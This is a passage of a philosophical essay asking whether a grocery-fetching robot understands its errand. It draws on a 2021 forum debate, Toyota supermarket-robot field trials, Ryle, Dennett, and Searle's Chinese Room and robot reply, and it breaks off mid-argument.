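# Does a robot that can fetch groceries understand what it is doing?

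## The grocery robot and the question about it

People disagree about whether a machine that does what it is asked understands the request. This disagreement is older than any useful robot. Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that nothing in principle prevents a computer from thinking. John Searle answered in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer could pass Turing's conversational test and still not think. Both men wrote about machines that exchange text. A robot that fetches groceries is a different case because it handles the things the words refer to.

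Both camps can start from the definition that understanding a request or an action means grasping what it is about well enough to act correctly on it. They disagree about whether understanding requires anything more.

### The exchange on The Philosophy Forum

Daemon (2021) started the discussion *The important question of what understanding is* on The Philosophy Forum, an online message board, on 29 September 2021. The opening post denied that a computer can understand anything. Daemon had worked as a translator for twenty years, using software that stores each phrase with its translation and suggests those translations when similar text comes up. The suggestions could feel spooky, but the software had never experienced gravity, pleasure or pain, so Daemon thought it could not understand "heavy" or "good". Another member, TheMadFool, had claimed that understanding begins with matching words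 to the things they stand for, which a computer can surely do.

InPitzotl, a programmer, agreed with Daemon about the translation software but not about machines in general. The software pairs "banana" with the Dutch "banaan" but never encounters a banana. Someone who asks for bananas from the store wants someone to bring them, not to translate the request into Dutch. So InPitzotl proposed a robot that receives this request, goes to the shop and comes back with the fruit. Daemon saw no significant difference between such a robot and the translation software, since people program both. InPitzotl thought the difference was enormous, because the robot could at least encounter a banana.

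On 13 October Daemon put the objection most sharply, arguing that a robot is not an individual, an entity, an agent or a person, so it is a category error to say that it is shopping. An agent acts toward goals rather than merely having events happen to it, though philosophers dispute the exact conditions. A category error applies a term to a kind of thing to which it cannot apply, as in saying that a number is asleep. If Daemon was right, watching the robot more closely could not settle whether it shops. Daemon allowed that people talk loosely about computers all the time, but suggested it would be more careful to say that the robot simulates shopping. A simulation reproduces the structure or behaviour of another process and may also be an instance of that process, but Daemon meant that this one is not. Daemon ended the post by asking InPitzotl whether the robot understands what it is doing.

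Twelve hours later, InPitzotl replied, doubting that any machine could effectively bring bananas home from a real shop without being an individual and an agent, though it need not be a person. Calling this simulation would be like holding that only girls can shop, so that a man who comes home with groceries has merely simulated shopping. That theory treats identical events differently for no good reason. The robot puts real bananas into a real cart, money moves between real accounts and the fruit arrives. InPitzotl saw no relevant difference that would make this simulated, and argued that an ingredient cannot be vital if everything gets done without it. InPitzotl answered yes to Daemon's closing question, claiming only that nothing could do this particular task well without understanding, not that doing a thing always amounts to understanding it.

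Daemon asserts that a robot is not an agent, but gives little argument for it at this stage of the thread. InPitzotl stipulates a robot that can complete the whole errand, as a thought experiment allows. Engineers have to build the robot, and their reports show how much of the errand a machine can now do and how it does it.

### One errand, step by step

Two papers from the Toyota Research Institute in California describe robots in ordinary supermarkets in enough detail to trace how they fetch groceries. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Bajracharya, Borders et al., 2024) reports six field tests, each a week long, over eighteen months. *SHOPPER* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2025, revised May 2026) describes a later robot of the same general build: a wheeled base, two arms (one with a gripper, the other with a suction tool), and pairs of cameras that measure depth.

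Toyota's robots get their orders from software, which draws a random list of twenty products and sets a quantity of one or two for each. To start from a spoken request instead, a builder would add a speech recogniser to turn sound into text and a language model to turn the text into a sequence of steps. *Task Planning for Mobile Manipulation in Retail Stores using Foundation Models* (Vakharia, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of roughly this kind for restocking shelves. It uses language models and models that also take in images to turn a user's prompt into a plan and revise the plan after errors. The team validated the system in simulation, not in a shop.

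A few days before the test, Toyota's team moves a rig of cameras through the store. Software picks out the products in the images, predicts each one's product code and stores the code with the product's position. The robot can then find the bananas by looking up their entry. On the night of the test, a route-planning algorithm orders the stops to keep the path short. The robot finds its position by matching its camera image against the stored map. As it drives, it estimates its movement from one image to the next, and because small errors add up, it matches against the map again at each stop. Huang and colleagues rely on this procedure to bring the robot within 40 centimetres of the right place. Such a map is the simpler half of what engineers call a world model, an internal representation of the surroundings and of how they would change if the robot acted.

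When the robot is in front of the shelf, one neural network draws boxes around the products in the camera image. A second compares the contents of each box with a product database and returns either a match or no match. A third separates the product from its background. If the target is not visible, the robot drives on to the next item. If the target is visible, the software uses depth measurements to build a cloud of points on its visible surface, then selects one of six ways to grasp it, such as suction on a flat face or a sideways grip on a bag. For loose produce, the software assumes the item is roughly an ellipsoid, fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the points, and samples possible grips around it.

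That assumption suits an orange better than a banana. Huang and colleagues list the banana among the awkward cases because the robot may fail to recognise that its target is one banana in a bunch. The software does not infer how the parts of an object are connected, so it cannot predict how the rest of the bunch will move when the gripper pulls.

Neither Toyota trial has a checkout. Paying would take a robot little computation, since a payment is already an exchange of data between computers. But for these machines, paying with real money from a real account, as InPitzotl describes, is still part of the thought experiment.

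**Correcting errors.** When the suction tool misses, the robot makes small probing movements until a pressure sensor detects a seal or time runs out. In the latest field test, these movements secured 14 of 17 missed grips. When an item catches on the lip of a shelf, the arm's controller converts the blocked backward pull into upward motion, which lifts the item over the lip. If a grasp fails, the robot detects the item again and restarts the procedure.

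Despite these corrections, once the arm starts moving, it carries out its planned movement almost entirely without checking where the item is. If the item slides aside, the grasp fails. The robot also doesn't detect when an item falls on the way to the basket.

**Delivering.** The robot plans a path back to its starting point and drives there with the basket. Nobody's doorstep comes into it.

A program called a finite state machine coordinates these steps. Its programmers define a set of states, such as navigating, detecting and grasping, and the conditions for switching between them. For instance, the robot switches to detecting when it arrives near the item.

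Other developers train a single network to do much of this work. Such a network, called a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from the term any system whose upper layer only picks from a list of pre-trained skills. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, one model reasons about physical space and makes plans, while a vision-language-action model converts images and language into motor control. The US start-up Physical Intelligence joined a language model of four billion parameters to a smaller network of 860 million that generates the motions, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A model of this type processes the instruction and the image together,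 and no line of code looks up "bananas", so it is much harder to identify where in the system the word affects the movement.

### What robots can do with groceries in 2026

In the last of the six early tests, Bajracharya and colleagues' robot completed 35.7% of its shopping runs and retrieved 28.9% of the items on its lists. A run counted as complete if the robot visited all twenty items, attempted the requested picks and drove back, even if many of the picks failed. The team also excluded glass, produce, refrigerated items and anything over 4.5 kilograms from the task.

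A run can take half an hour and consists of hundreds of actions in a row, so a robot can be very good at each action and still have a poor completion rate. If each action succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of *n* actions succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which has already fallen to about 0.355 at *n* = 103.

Huang and colleagues tested their robot on a wider range of goods, which now included refrigerated items and produce. Over three nights and more than ten hours of running time, it made 335 pick attempts and got the item into the basket in 61% of them. That is higher than the earlier 28.9%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counts every item on the list, including those the robot never reached when a run broke off. Heavy, bulky or otherwise unsuitable items accounted for 36% of the failed picks, and perception errors,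 meaning missed obstacles or a badly outlined item, for only 5.6%. Most of the failures came from gripping items and pulling them out. The count may understate perception failures, however, since a robot that cannot see its item moves on, presumably without adding an attempt to the total.

People still do much of the work in these trials. They map the store beforehand and run the robot after closing time so that customers don't block the products. In the earlier tests, an operator also held a remote stop button in case the robot was about to damage itself or the store. The team designed the six grasp strategies by hand, after what it calls "substantial iteration".

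Trained networks still require this labour, but in different places. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot restocking crisps in a supermarket task. A general-purpose vision-language-action model failed at the task after straightforward additional training. It became competent once the team had matched the timing of its control signals, selected the training data carefully, highlighted the relevant objects in the camera image and given the model less of the work. The paper concludes that the gap between laboratory and shop is chiefly a problem of system integration rather than network design. One task with one type of product is limited evidence for so general a conclusion, though Toyota's experience also supports it.

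Household robots can do a wider range of tasks. Physical Intelligence reports a model from April 2025 that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen or bedroom, and a form of memory from March 2026 that allows tasks of more than ten minutes. In *π0.7* (2026), the company claims that its next model follows new commands and performs tasks absent from its training data, including using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. But it describes only "first signs" that the model recombines skills to solve new problems. In October 2026, the company opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its models with data from their own robots.

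These are developers' accounts of their own products, and some are frank about the state of the field. Parada (2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest system in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* by saying that people still pre-program most robots, or steer them remotely, for narrow, repetitive tasks. The version that runs on a robot's own hardware was available only to selected testers when Google DeepMind published its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

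So different robots can already do most parts of InPitzotl's errand under arranged conditions. His argument doesn't depend on when someone combines these abilities in one machine, since it concerns what would be true of a robot that succeeded. But the details above bear on what would count as success.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that the robot went and bought bananas may be claiming any of the following:

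1. The robot does the errand.
2. It understands the words of the request.
3. It knows what it is doing.
4. It experiences something.

In people these nearly always come as a set, which is probably why the forum thread slid from one to another so easily.

We can mostly tell whether the robot does the errand by checking the kitchen for groceries. A single success might be luck, so it is more useful to ask about competence, the reliable ability to do a task in the circumstances where it normally arises. A robot that works at night from a recent map is partly competent. Daemon could grant every observable fact here, including that fruit moved from shop to house. Daemon's objection was to calling this "shopping", on the grounds that only agents shop.

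Understanding words is separate from being able to fetch groceries. Toyota's robots do a fair part of the errand from a list of product entries, without receiving a sentence. The translation software handles "banana" in two languages but can't fetch anything. It lacks the grounding that InPitzotl's robot has, which is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the things in the world that it stands for. In Toyota's robots, this connection runs from the product code, through the database, to the object in front of the camera.

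Whether such a chain gives the code a meaning for the robot is a separate question. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". They call it "derived" when a thing is about something only because people interpret or use it that way, as with the word "bananas" on a paper shopping list. Daemon held that the same is true of whatever is inside a computer. On this view, the representation exists for the computer's users, and the machine itself contains only electric current.

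Knowing what one is doing seems to take more than following the words of a request. A courier with a sealed box can read the address and deliver on time without knowing that he is carrying bananas, or that somebody wants them for a cake. Toyota's finite state machine tracks which step the robot has reached, but nothing in the published design represents what the food is for. If a builder added a language model that produced true sentences about cakes, people would still argue over whether the robot knew the purpose or merely contained sentences about it. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system rather than by what the system is made of, would ask whether the stored information guides the robot as a shopper's knowledge guides the shopper.

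Daemon and InPitzotl agreed that the robot has no experience, a point InPitzotl made repeatedly. Experience here means conscious feeling or perceiving, as when a person tastes a banana or wants one. They disagreed about what follows. Daemon argued that to understand something is to relate it correctly to the world, and that one can know the world only through experience, so the robot doesn't understand the words or know what it is doing, however many bananas it delivers. InPitzotl considered experience unnecessary because it doesn't explain how a request leads the robot to bring fruit. He pointed out that a person who speaks no English has plenty of experience but won't bring a banana when asked for one in English.

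## The case that the robot understands because it succeeds

Suppose the robot works. Someone at home asks it for bananas, it goes to an ordinary shop during opening hours, and it comes back with bananas, most days of the year. Later in the forum thread, InPitzotl and Daemon argued over how much follows from that. InPitzotl thought it was enough to show that the robot understands. He never numbered his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

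1. A shop varies in too many ways, and too unpredictably, for any fixed routine to bring bananas home reliably.
2. So a machine that reliably brings them home must represent its goal, pick out what matters to that goal, compare what it predicted with what actually happens, and correct itself when the two differ.
3. To do all this in response to a request is to understand the request.
4. The robot reliably brings bananas home when someone asks for them.
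5. So the robot understands the request.

Steps 1 and 2 are about shops and machines, and an engineer could in principle check them. Step 3 is a claim about what understanding is. InPitzotl stipulates step 4.

### The wind-up doll

InPitzotl supports step 1 by imagining someone who tries to fetch the bananas with a wind-up doll. Its builder may give it any sequence of movements, however elaborate, but the doll performs that same sequence every time, whatever is happening around it. The builder therefore has to foresee everything. If a breeze turns the doll by one degree at the front door, it will be about 1.75 metres off course after 100 metres, which is enough to miss the shop entrance. Even if it gets inside, shoppers may be in its way and the staff may have moved the bananas.

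Suppose twenty things about the shop can each be one of two ways: the door is open or shut, a trolley blocks the first aisle or doesn't, the bananas are on the left or the right of the stand, and so on. These conditions combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If every condition affects where the doll must step or reach, any one choreography fits exactly one of those arrangements. A real shop has far more possible arrangements, since positions vary continuously and people keep moving while the doll walks. InPitzotl accepts that some choreography would work for the shop as it will be on a given afternoon, but the builder has no way of knowing which one.

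A machine that succeeds regularly must find out about the shop as it goes. On InPitzotl's account, it has to represent the goal, pick out the relevant parts of a changing environment, weigh them against the goal and act on the result. In a later post he adds that it must compare predicted consequences with actual ones, which a thermostat wired backwards fails to do when it keeps heating a hot room. He calls the whole list "virtually a derived requirement of the problem spec", meaning that an engineer could work it out from a description of the errand, without any theory of the mind. He says a machine that does these things is literally trying to buy bananas.

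The arms of Toyota's supermarket robots reach for an item almost blindly, following a fixed routine that works as long as the item stays put. Such a routine is good enough for a short stretch in which little changes, and a robot can string many of these stretches together with checks in between. Step 1 still holds because it concerns the whole errand, but step 2 may require only a little checking.

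There is also a gap between the two steps. The doll shows that a successful machine must respond to its surroundings, but a machine could perhaps do that without representing a goal. A machine with twenty sensors and a stored routine for each of the 1,048,576 arrangements could get through the simplified shop by looking up what to do. The philosopher Ned Block devised a similar lookup-table machine to show that a mechanism without intelligence could behave intelligently. InPitzotl could answer that nobody could compile such a table for a real shop, and he would probably be right, but then step 2 applies only to machines that people can build.

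### Joe and the robot, in English and in Dutch

Daemon could accept all of this and still deny that the robot understands, on the grounds that understanding requires experience and the robot has none. InPitzotl grants both claims for the sake of argument, then compares the robot with Joe, a man who speaks English but no Dutch. The robot also takes requests only in English.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Dutch |
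|---|---|---|
| **Joe** | Brings bananas. On Daemon's view, he understands. | Brings nothing. On Daemon's view, he does not understand. |
| **The robot** | Brings bananas. On Daemon's view, it does not understand. | Brings nothing. On Daemon's view, it does not understand. |

To predict whether bananas will arrive, one needs to know the language of the request. Knowing who has experiences doesn't help, because Joe has them in both columns and fails in one, while the robot lacks them in both and succeeds in one. Yet Daemon has to describe the two successes differently, and InPitzotl complains that experience adds nothing here except that difference in description. He compares it to an epicycle, one of the extra circles astronomers added to their model of the heavens to keep the Earth at the centre.

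The table is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because someone could draw the same one for a shopkeeper and a vending machine, with euros and pounds in place of English and Dutch. Both hand over a bottle of water for two euros and neither does for two pounds, yet nobody concludes that the vending machine understands money as the shopkeeper does. The same pattern of successes and failures can have very different causes, so the table supports InPitzotl's case only in combination with the doll, which is his reason for thinking that fetching bananas takes much more than a mechanism like the vending machine's.

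A table with more columns might show a difference that experience could explain. TheMadFool had suggested that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and a kind stranger both seem to understand a traveller who asks for the nearest hotel. The stranger mentions a good one, and Daemon took this to show that the stranger has grasped a wish the traveller never stated, and knows from experience what a good hotel is. Joe may likewise do better than the robot if someone asks for "some nice bananas for the children", though perhaps not if the robot's makers trained it on enough examples of fruit that people liked. But any difference would be in what Joe and the robot can do, so InPitzotl could accept it as a difference in how much they understand and still leave experience out.

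Daemon also says that the robot depends on experience indirectly. It "piggybacks on our understanding", because nobody could have programmed it to buy bananas if nobody had ever experienced bananas and shops. This is plausible as an account of how the robot came about, and it means that experience is part of the full explanation of why the fruit arrives. But Joe also learned much of what he knows about shops from other people, so the robot's dependence on other people's understanding doesn't show that it has none of its own.

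### Knowing how

InPitzotl's argument resembles an older one about people. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the doctrine that people act intelligently only when a separate inner act of thinking guides what they do. He pointed out that thinking is itself something people do well or badly. If each intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering the right rule, that act would need an earlier one too, and nobody could begin to act intelligently.

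Ryle's example is a chess player who can recite every rule and maxim but still plays badly. He doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or he sees it and can't apply it. Another rule about how to apply the rules won't help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle concludes that a clever player's intelligence is in the playing. For him, acting intelligently, like dancing gracefully, is doing one thing in a certain way, and doesn't involve a second performance in the head.

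On this view, a language model that writes a perfect plan for buying bananas, connected to a body that can't carry it out, is like the bad chess player, and the way to find out whether a machine knows how to shop is to watch it shop. Ryle's regress doesn't refute Daemon, however, because the regress applies to people who require an extra act of thinking. Daemon requires experience, which isn't something anyone does cleverly or stupidly.

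Ryle didn't think success was enough, either. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he observes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we call the people responsible intelligent, not the clock or the seal. In his view, an intelligent performer applies standards as well as meeting them, and is ready to notice and correct lapses. When Toyota's robot probes around after a missed grip, InPitzotl can say that it is correcting a lapse. Daemon can say that the engineers applied the standard when they wrote the probing routine, and that the robot merely meets it, like the clock.

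Many philosophers take Ryle to hold the simpler view that knowing how to do something is just being able to do it. Small argues in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* that this misreads him. Others reject Ryle's conclusion. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the present debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how is a form of knowing that something is the case. On their account, to know how to swim is to know of some way of swimming that it is a way to swim. A robot that knew how to shop would then have to know truths about shopping, and so presumably have beliefs. It is harder to establish that a robot has beliefs than that it delivered the groceries.

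Others defend the simpler view that a system's performance constitutes its understanding, whatever goes on inside. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), call such accounts "ability-based" and find a precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. They contrast these with "model-based" accounts, which hold that understanding consists of the right internal representations or processes. InPitzotl also starts from performance, but he treats the robot's success as a sign of what must be going on inside it, and step 3 then identifies understanding with those inner processes. He can therefore deny that the machine with a million stored routines understands anything, even if it never fails. To deny this, someone with a purely ability-based account would have to find some performance that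 the stored routines don't cover.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who studied under Ryle, developed the best-known theory on this side. In "True Believers", a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary on a forum for AI safety researchers, applies them to a housekeeping robot. From the physical stance, one predicts the robot's movements from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

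This last method, predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires, is quick to apply to the grocery robot. The robot wants bananas, it believes they are at the far end of the fruit aisle, and its cameras can see a pallet blocking the way, so it will go round. A neighbour who knows nothing about robotics can predict this. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way. He thinks they are more than a manner of speaking, because whether the predictions come true is an objective fact.

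The theory also lets one say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, which may seem a reason to reject it. Dennett replies that such a belief has very little content. If the same device were connected to a water tank, it would control the water level without any internal change, so nothing inside it was specifically about temperature. The more a machine can sense and do, the harder it is to make such swaps. A grocery robot moved to a pumping station would respond to the change or break down. Its internal organisation fits a particular kind of world, which is what Dennett means by representing one. He sees "no magic moment" on the way from simple thermostats through household robots to people.

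InPitzotl thinks that the thermostat only metaphorically tries to control the temperature, while the robot literally tries to buy bananas. On Dennett's view, the two differ only in degree, though by a lot. Dennett's view also requires less than step 2 provides, because a system can be predictable from the intentional stance without containing a separate item for each belief and goal. jbkjr gives bacteria and ants as examples of creatures that may represent their surroundings only implicitly, in the way they are organised.

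One difficulty is that people who know different things will find different stances useful. Toyota's engineers wrote their robot's control program and can predict its behaviour from the design. jbkjr concludes that a system stops looking like an agent to someone who fully understands its workings, and that whether it is one depends on the observer. It would be odd, though, if the robot stopped understanding its owner's request because the owner learned how it worked. Dennett gives a better answer by imagining Martians who can calculate every human movement from physics and so never think of us as believing anything. They would still miss a real pattern in our behaviour. An engineer who never attributes desires to the robot would also miss such a pattern, if the robot's behaviour is rich enough to contain one.

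### Competence without comprehension

Dennett later coined the phrase "competence without comprehension", which seems to favour the other side. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he argued that nature and technology are full of it. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite knows the plan. People who worked as calculators before electronic computers had to understand some arithmetic, but Turing showed that a machine can do their job without knowing what arithmetic is. A robot might fetch bananas in the same way. The engineers know why it should use suction on flat surfaces, but the robot only benefits from their knowledge.

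Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, so he is not conceding Daemon's point here. In his view, the robot needs no further ingredient, such as experience. If it fails to comprehend the errand, that is because there are other things it can't do. Perhaps it can't say why it chose suction, query a list that asks for two hundred bananas when the owner surely meant two, or pick out riper ones when somebody wants to bake a cake.

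Even so, this is a problem for step 3. If a machine can be competent at an errand without comprehending it, regular deliveries are not enough to show understanding. InPitzotl must either say which further competences would be enough or argue that shopping in an open shop already requires them. The second option fits what he wrote, since he claimed only that nothing could do this particular task well without understanding. But it makes his conclusion depend on how hard the task is.

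### Going whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest recent case of this kind, though about chatbots. *Going Whole Hog* argues that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. They then link this understanding to other mental features. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Given these links, anyone who accepts the first observation must accept nearly everything else.

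Cappelen and Dever set robots aside because they raise too many issues of their own, and they also decline to discuss consciousness. But their argument easily extends to robots. It would start instead from the observation that someone asked the robot for bananas and it understood and fetched them. The same links then lead from that observation to knowledge, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever differ from InPitzotl and Dennett over how behaviour supports the conclusion. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind. They insist that they are not functionalists, and do not claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and we don't become less confident because an innocent man could conceivably stand there with a knife. Likewise, they argue, an imaginary machine that behaves like us without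 understanding shows only that the evidence could mislead us, which we already knew. To weaken the conclusion, a sceptic has to identify some feature that understanding requires and show that the system lacks it.

Cappelen and Dever also ask what anyone gains by accepting the success and denying the rest. They say that if a chatbot knows nothing, its correct answers look like an unexplained fluke. This is less persuasive for Toyota's robots, because the engineers can explain their successes by a map, a product database and some neural networks. Cappelen and Dever would call it a fallacy to infer that the robot is *just* those things. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. They are right that a mechanical explanation doesn't exclude knowledge, since there is presumably one for Joe too. But this only answers an objection, and isn't a reason to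 add knowledge to an explanation that already works.

Much therefore depends on whether we can trust the first observation. Cappelen and Dever think we can, because people are very good at telling things with minds from things without them. If pressed, they would put our accuracy well above 99%, since we rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or fail to recognize that a colleague has a mind. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly.

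But these are mostly easy cases. Cappelen and Dever themselves note that we may only be good at recognising people, and infer minds from that. If so, our record is no evidence that we can recognise minds in other kinds of body. They reply that audiences readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, but that doesn't show the attributions are correct. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which treats their programme as interesting and important, accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. A robot with two arms and a shopping basket probably encourages such assumptions even more, so an onlooker's impression that it understood is fairly weak evidence.

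### A shop arranged to suit the machine

The doll fails because the shop is unpredictable, so the argument weakens whenever people make the shop more predictable. If the staff fix seventeen of the twenty conditions in advance, the remaining three can combine in only 2³ = 8 ways, and the doll needs only eight stored routines.

Suppose each of the twenty conditions independently has a 0.9 probability of being as the wind-up doll's builder expected. The doll's single fixed routine then works with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If careful preparation of the shop raises 0.9 to 0.99, the doll brings the bananas home about 82% of the time, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

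People also prepared the Toyota trials this way, mapping the store beforehand and running the robots after closing time. The robots were still far from dolls, because they had to find products on the shelves and recover from missed grips. But each of these arrangements removed some of the variation that leads InPitzotl to infer that the machine must understand.

Human shoppers also have help. Shops have signs, price labels and straight aisles because people would struggle without them, and Joe might come back empty-handed from a street market in a foreign city. So an arranged environment doesn't by itself disqualify the robot. The robot should be judged by how much variation it can handle on its own, and the best test is to change things its makers didn't prepare it for. Chen and colleagues report that AI researchers already treat success on unfamiliar cases as better evidence of understanding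 than success on familiar ones, and often treat failure on unfamiliar cases as a failure to understand. Chen and colleagues also advise matching the claim to what was tested. A robot that has succeeded only at night in one mapped store may show some understanding of fetching bananas in that store at night, which is much less than InPitzotl wants.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in a comment on jbkjr's post. Attributing beliefs and goals to a system may predict its behaviour well in every situation anyone has observed, but this doesn't explain why the predictions should hold in a new situation. To explain that, we need to know something about how the system works.

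Failures also need careful interpretation. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children often give irrelevant answers and plainly have minds. Most of the later Toyota robot's failures came from gripping and pulling. A man with a broken wrist would drop things too, even though he knew what someone had asked him to buy. Success rates depend on physical ability as well as understanding, so neither a high rate nor a low one directly measures understanding.

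### From success to understanding

Suppose the robot has passed every such test, in shops that nobody prepared. Steps 1 and 2 then look strong, and anyone who takes understanding a request to mean only grasping it well enough to act correctly on it should agree that the robot understands. Daemon means more than that. When InPitzotl explained that agents, unlike thermostats, tolerate the unexpected, Daemon replied that this might be so, but asked why it should count as trying. InPitzotl answered that Daemon had mistaken a description for a definition, and that what mattered was that the robot defers to how the world is. This describes the robot's behavior better, but it doesn't explain why that behavior is understanding, and more successful shopping trips wouldn't explain it either.

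Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up its answers in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates them from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Two scientists who agree on both scores and on how both programs work can still disagree about which one understands falling objects better. One who thinks that performance constitutes understanding may choose the first, while one who treats performance as indirect evidence of a program's inner workings may choose the second. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the same split over chatbots. Some people attribute chatbots' successes to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching, which Millière and Buckner trace to deep disagreements about the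 nature of language and cognition.

InPitzotl argues for step 3 by claiming that nothing can be essential to understanding if the whole job gets done without it. But this principle is false for other words, such as "forged". A perfect forgery of a banknote buys the same bananas as a genuine one, but it is still forged because of where it came from. Whether a machine understands could likewise depend on its history, or on something it feels, as well as on what it gets done.

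The robot's understanding could be a forgery, but that possibility doesn't show that it is one. We can say exactly what a forged banknote lacks and why people care about it. Someone who denies that a reliably successful robot understands should give a similar account, and Cappelen and Dever demand the same of their sceptics. Daemon's candidate for the missing feature is experience, while Searle's is meaning, which he thinks no program can get from handling symbols.

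## The case that the robot only manipulates symbols

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's team at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about very short stories, using "scripts" that described what usually happens in a place like a restaurant. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) attacked that claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He said his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's work, and he meant it to cover any simulation of human thinking on a digital computer, so it also covers the computer inside a grocery robot.

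### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. When people outside push slips of Chinese characters under the door, he matches the shapes to those in the book and follows its instructions to send other characters back. Unknown to him, the slips are questions and he is returning good answers, so the people outside think someone inside speaks Chinese. Yet he still doesn't know, for instance, which characters mean "hamburger". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running the right program, since no computer has anything that the man lacks.

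This is a refutation by counterexample. Let *p* range over programs for conversing fluently in Chinese, and *x* over everything that could run one, including a man with a rule book. Write R(*x*, *p*) for "*x* runs *p*" and U(*x*) for "*x* understands Chinese". Searle's target, which he calls strong AI, is the view that some such program is enough for understanding:

∃*p* ∀*x* (R(*x*, *p*) → U(*x*))

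Searle claims that, whatever the program, something could run it without understanding, namely himself:

∀*p* ∃*x* (R(*x*, *p*) ∧ ¬U(*x*))

The second formula negates the first, so strong AI is false if the thought experiment works. Because Searle regards brains as machines, he doesn't conclude that machines can't think.

In 1984 he gave a more general argument, which turns on the difference between syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them) and semantics (what the symbols mean):

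1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, which is to say semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The Chinese Room is meant to support step 3. Several critics think that step relies too heavily on the words "by itself". In David Chalmers's parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. But a baker turns the recipe into a physical process, and a running computer is a physical process too. A defender of Searle can answer that we know how flour and heat make a cake crumbly, while nobody has shown how voltages make a symbol mean something. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that voltages couldn't do it.

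Today's robots rely on trained networks, which contain no rule book about restaurants or bananas. This makes less difference than it seems to, because running a network means multiplying and adding a great many numbers, and a patient man with a pencil could do that without learning what any of the sums were for. Paul and Patricia Churchland accept Searle's conclusion about rule-following programs but not about networks, and they point out that none of their neurons understands English, although their whole brains do. If their objection is good, it applies to any kind of program, because it challenges the inference that the room doesn't understand because the man inside doesn't.

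### The man inside the robot

People who make what Searle calls the robot reply agree with him about the room, because a computer shut away from the world can't know what a hamburger is. Most of us know because we have seen, made or eaten one, or can relate hamburgers to other things we have come across. They propose giving the computer a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and letting it learn as a child does, so that it might come to attach meanings to its symbols. InPitzotl made a similar point when he said that his robot, unlike Daemon's translation software, could at least encounter a banana.

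Searle answers by putting the room inside the robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, in this version, some of the symbols the man receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors. If the robot were sent to buy bananas, the man would receive a slip asking for them in Chinese. He would look up the numbers coming in from the camera and write down other numbers, which would turn the wheels and close the gripper. The robot would bring the bananas home, but the man would never have seen them and wouldn't know that he had been to a shop. Searle concludes that the robot "has no intentional states at all", as quoted in Lee's *The Robot Reply*.

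This answer does establish that a camera gives the computer more numbers, not a picture in which it can see the bananas. The numbers are no more self-explanatory than the Chinese characters, so they give the man more work but no more insight. If cameras and arms make a difference to meaning, it must be because of how the numbers are connected to bananas, not because of anything the man could find in the numbers.

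The robot reply therefore gives up strong AI. The philosopher Tim Crane, who ends up with a version of it, says openly that it concedes that thinking "cannot be simply symbol manipulation". Its supporters make a weaker claim, with an extra condition. Write C(*x*) for "*x* has the right causal connections with the world":

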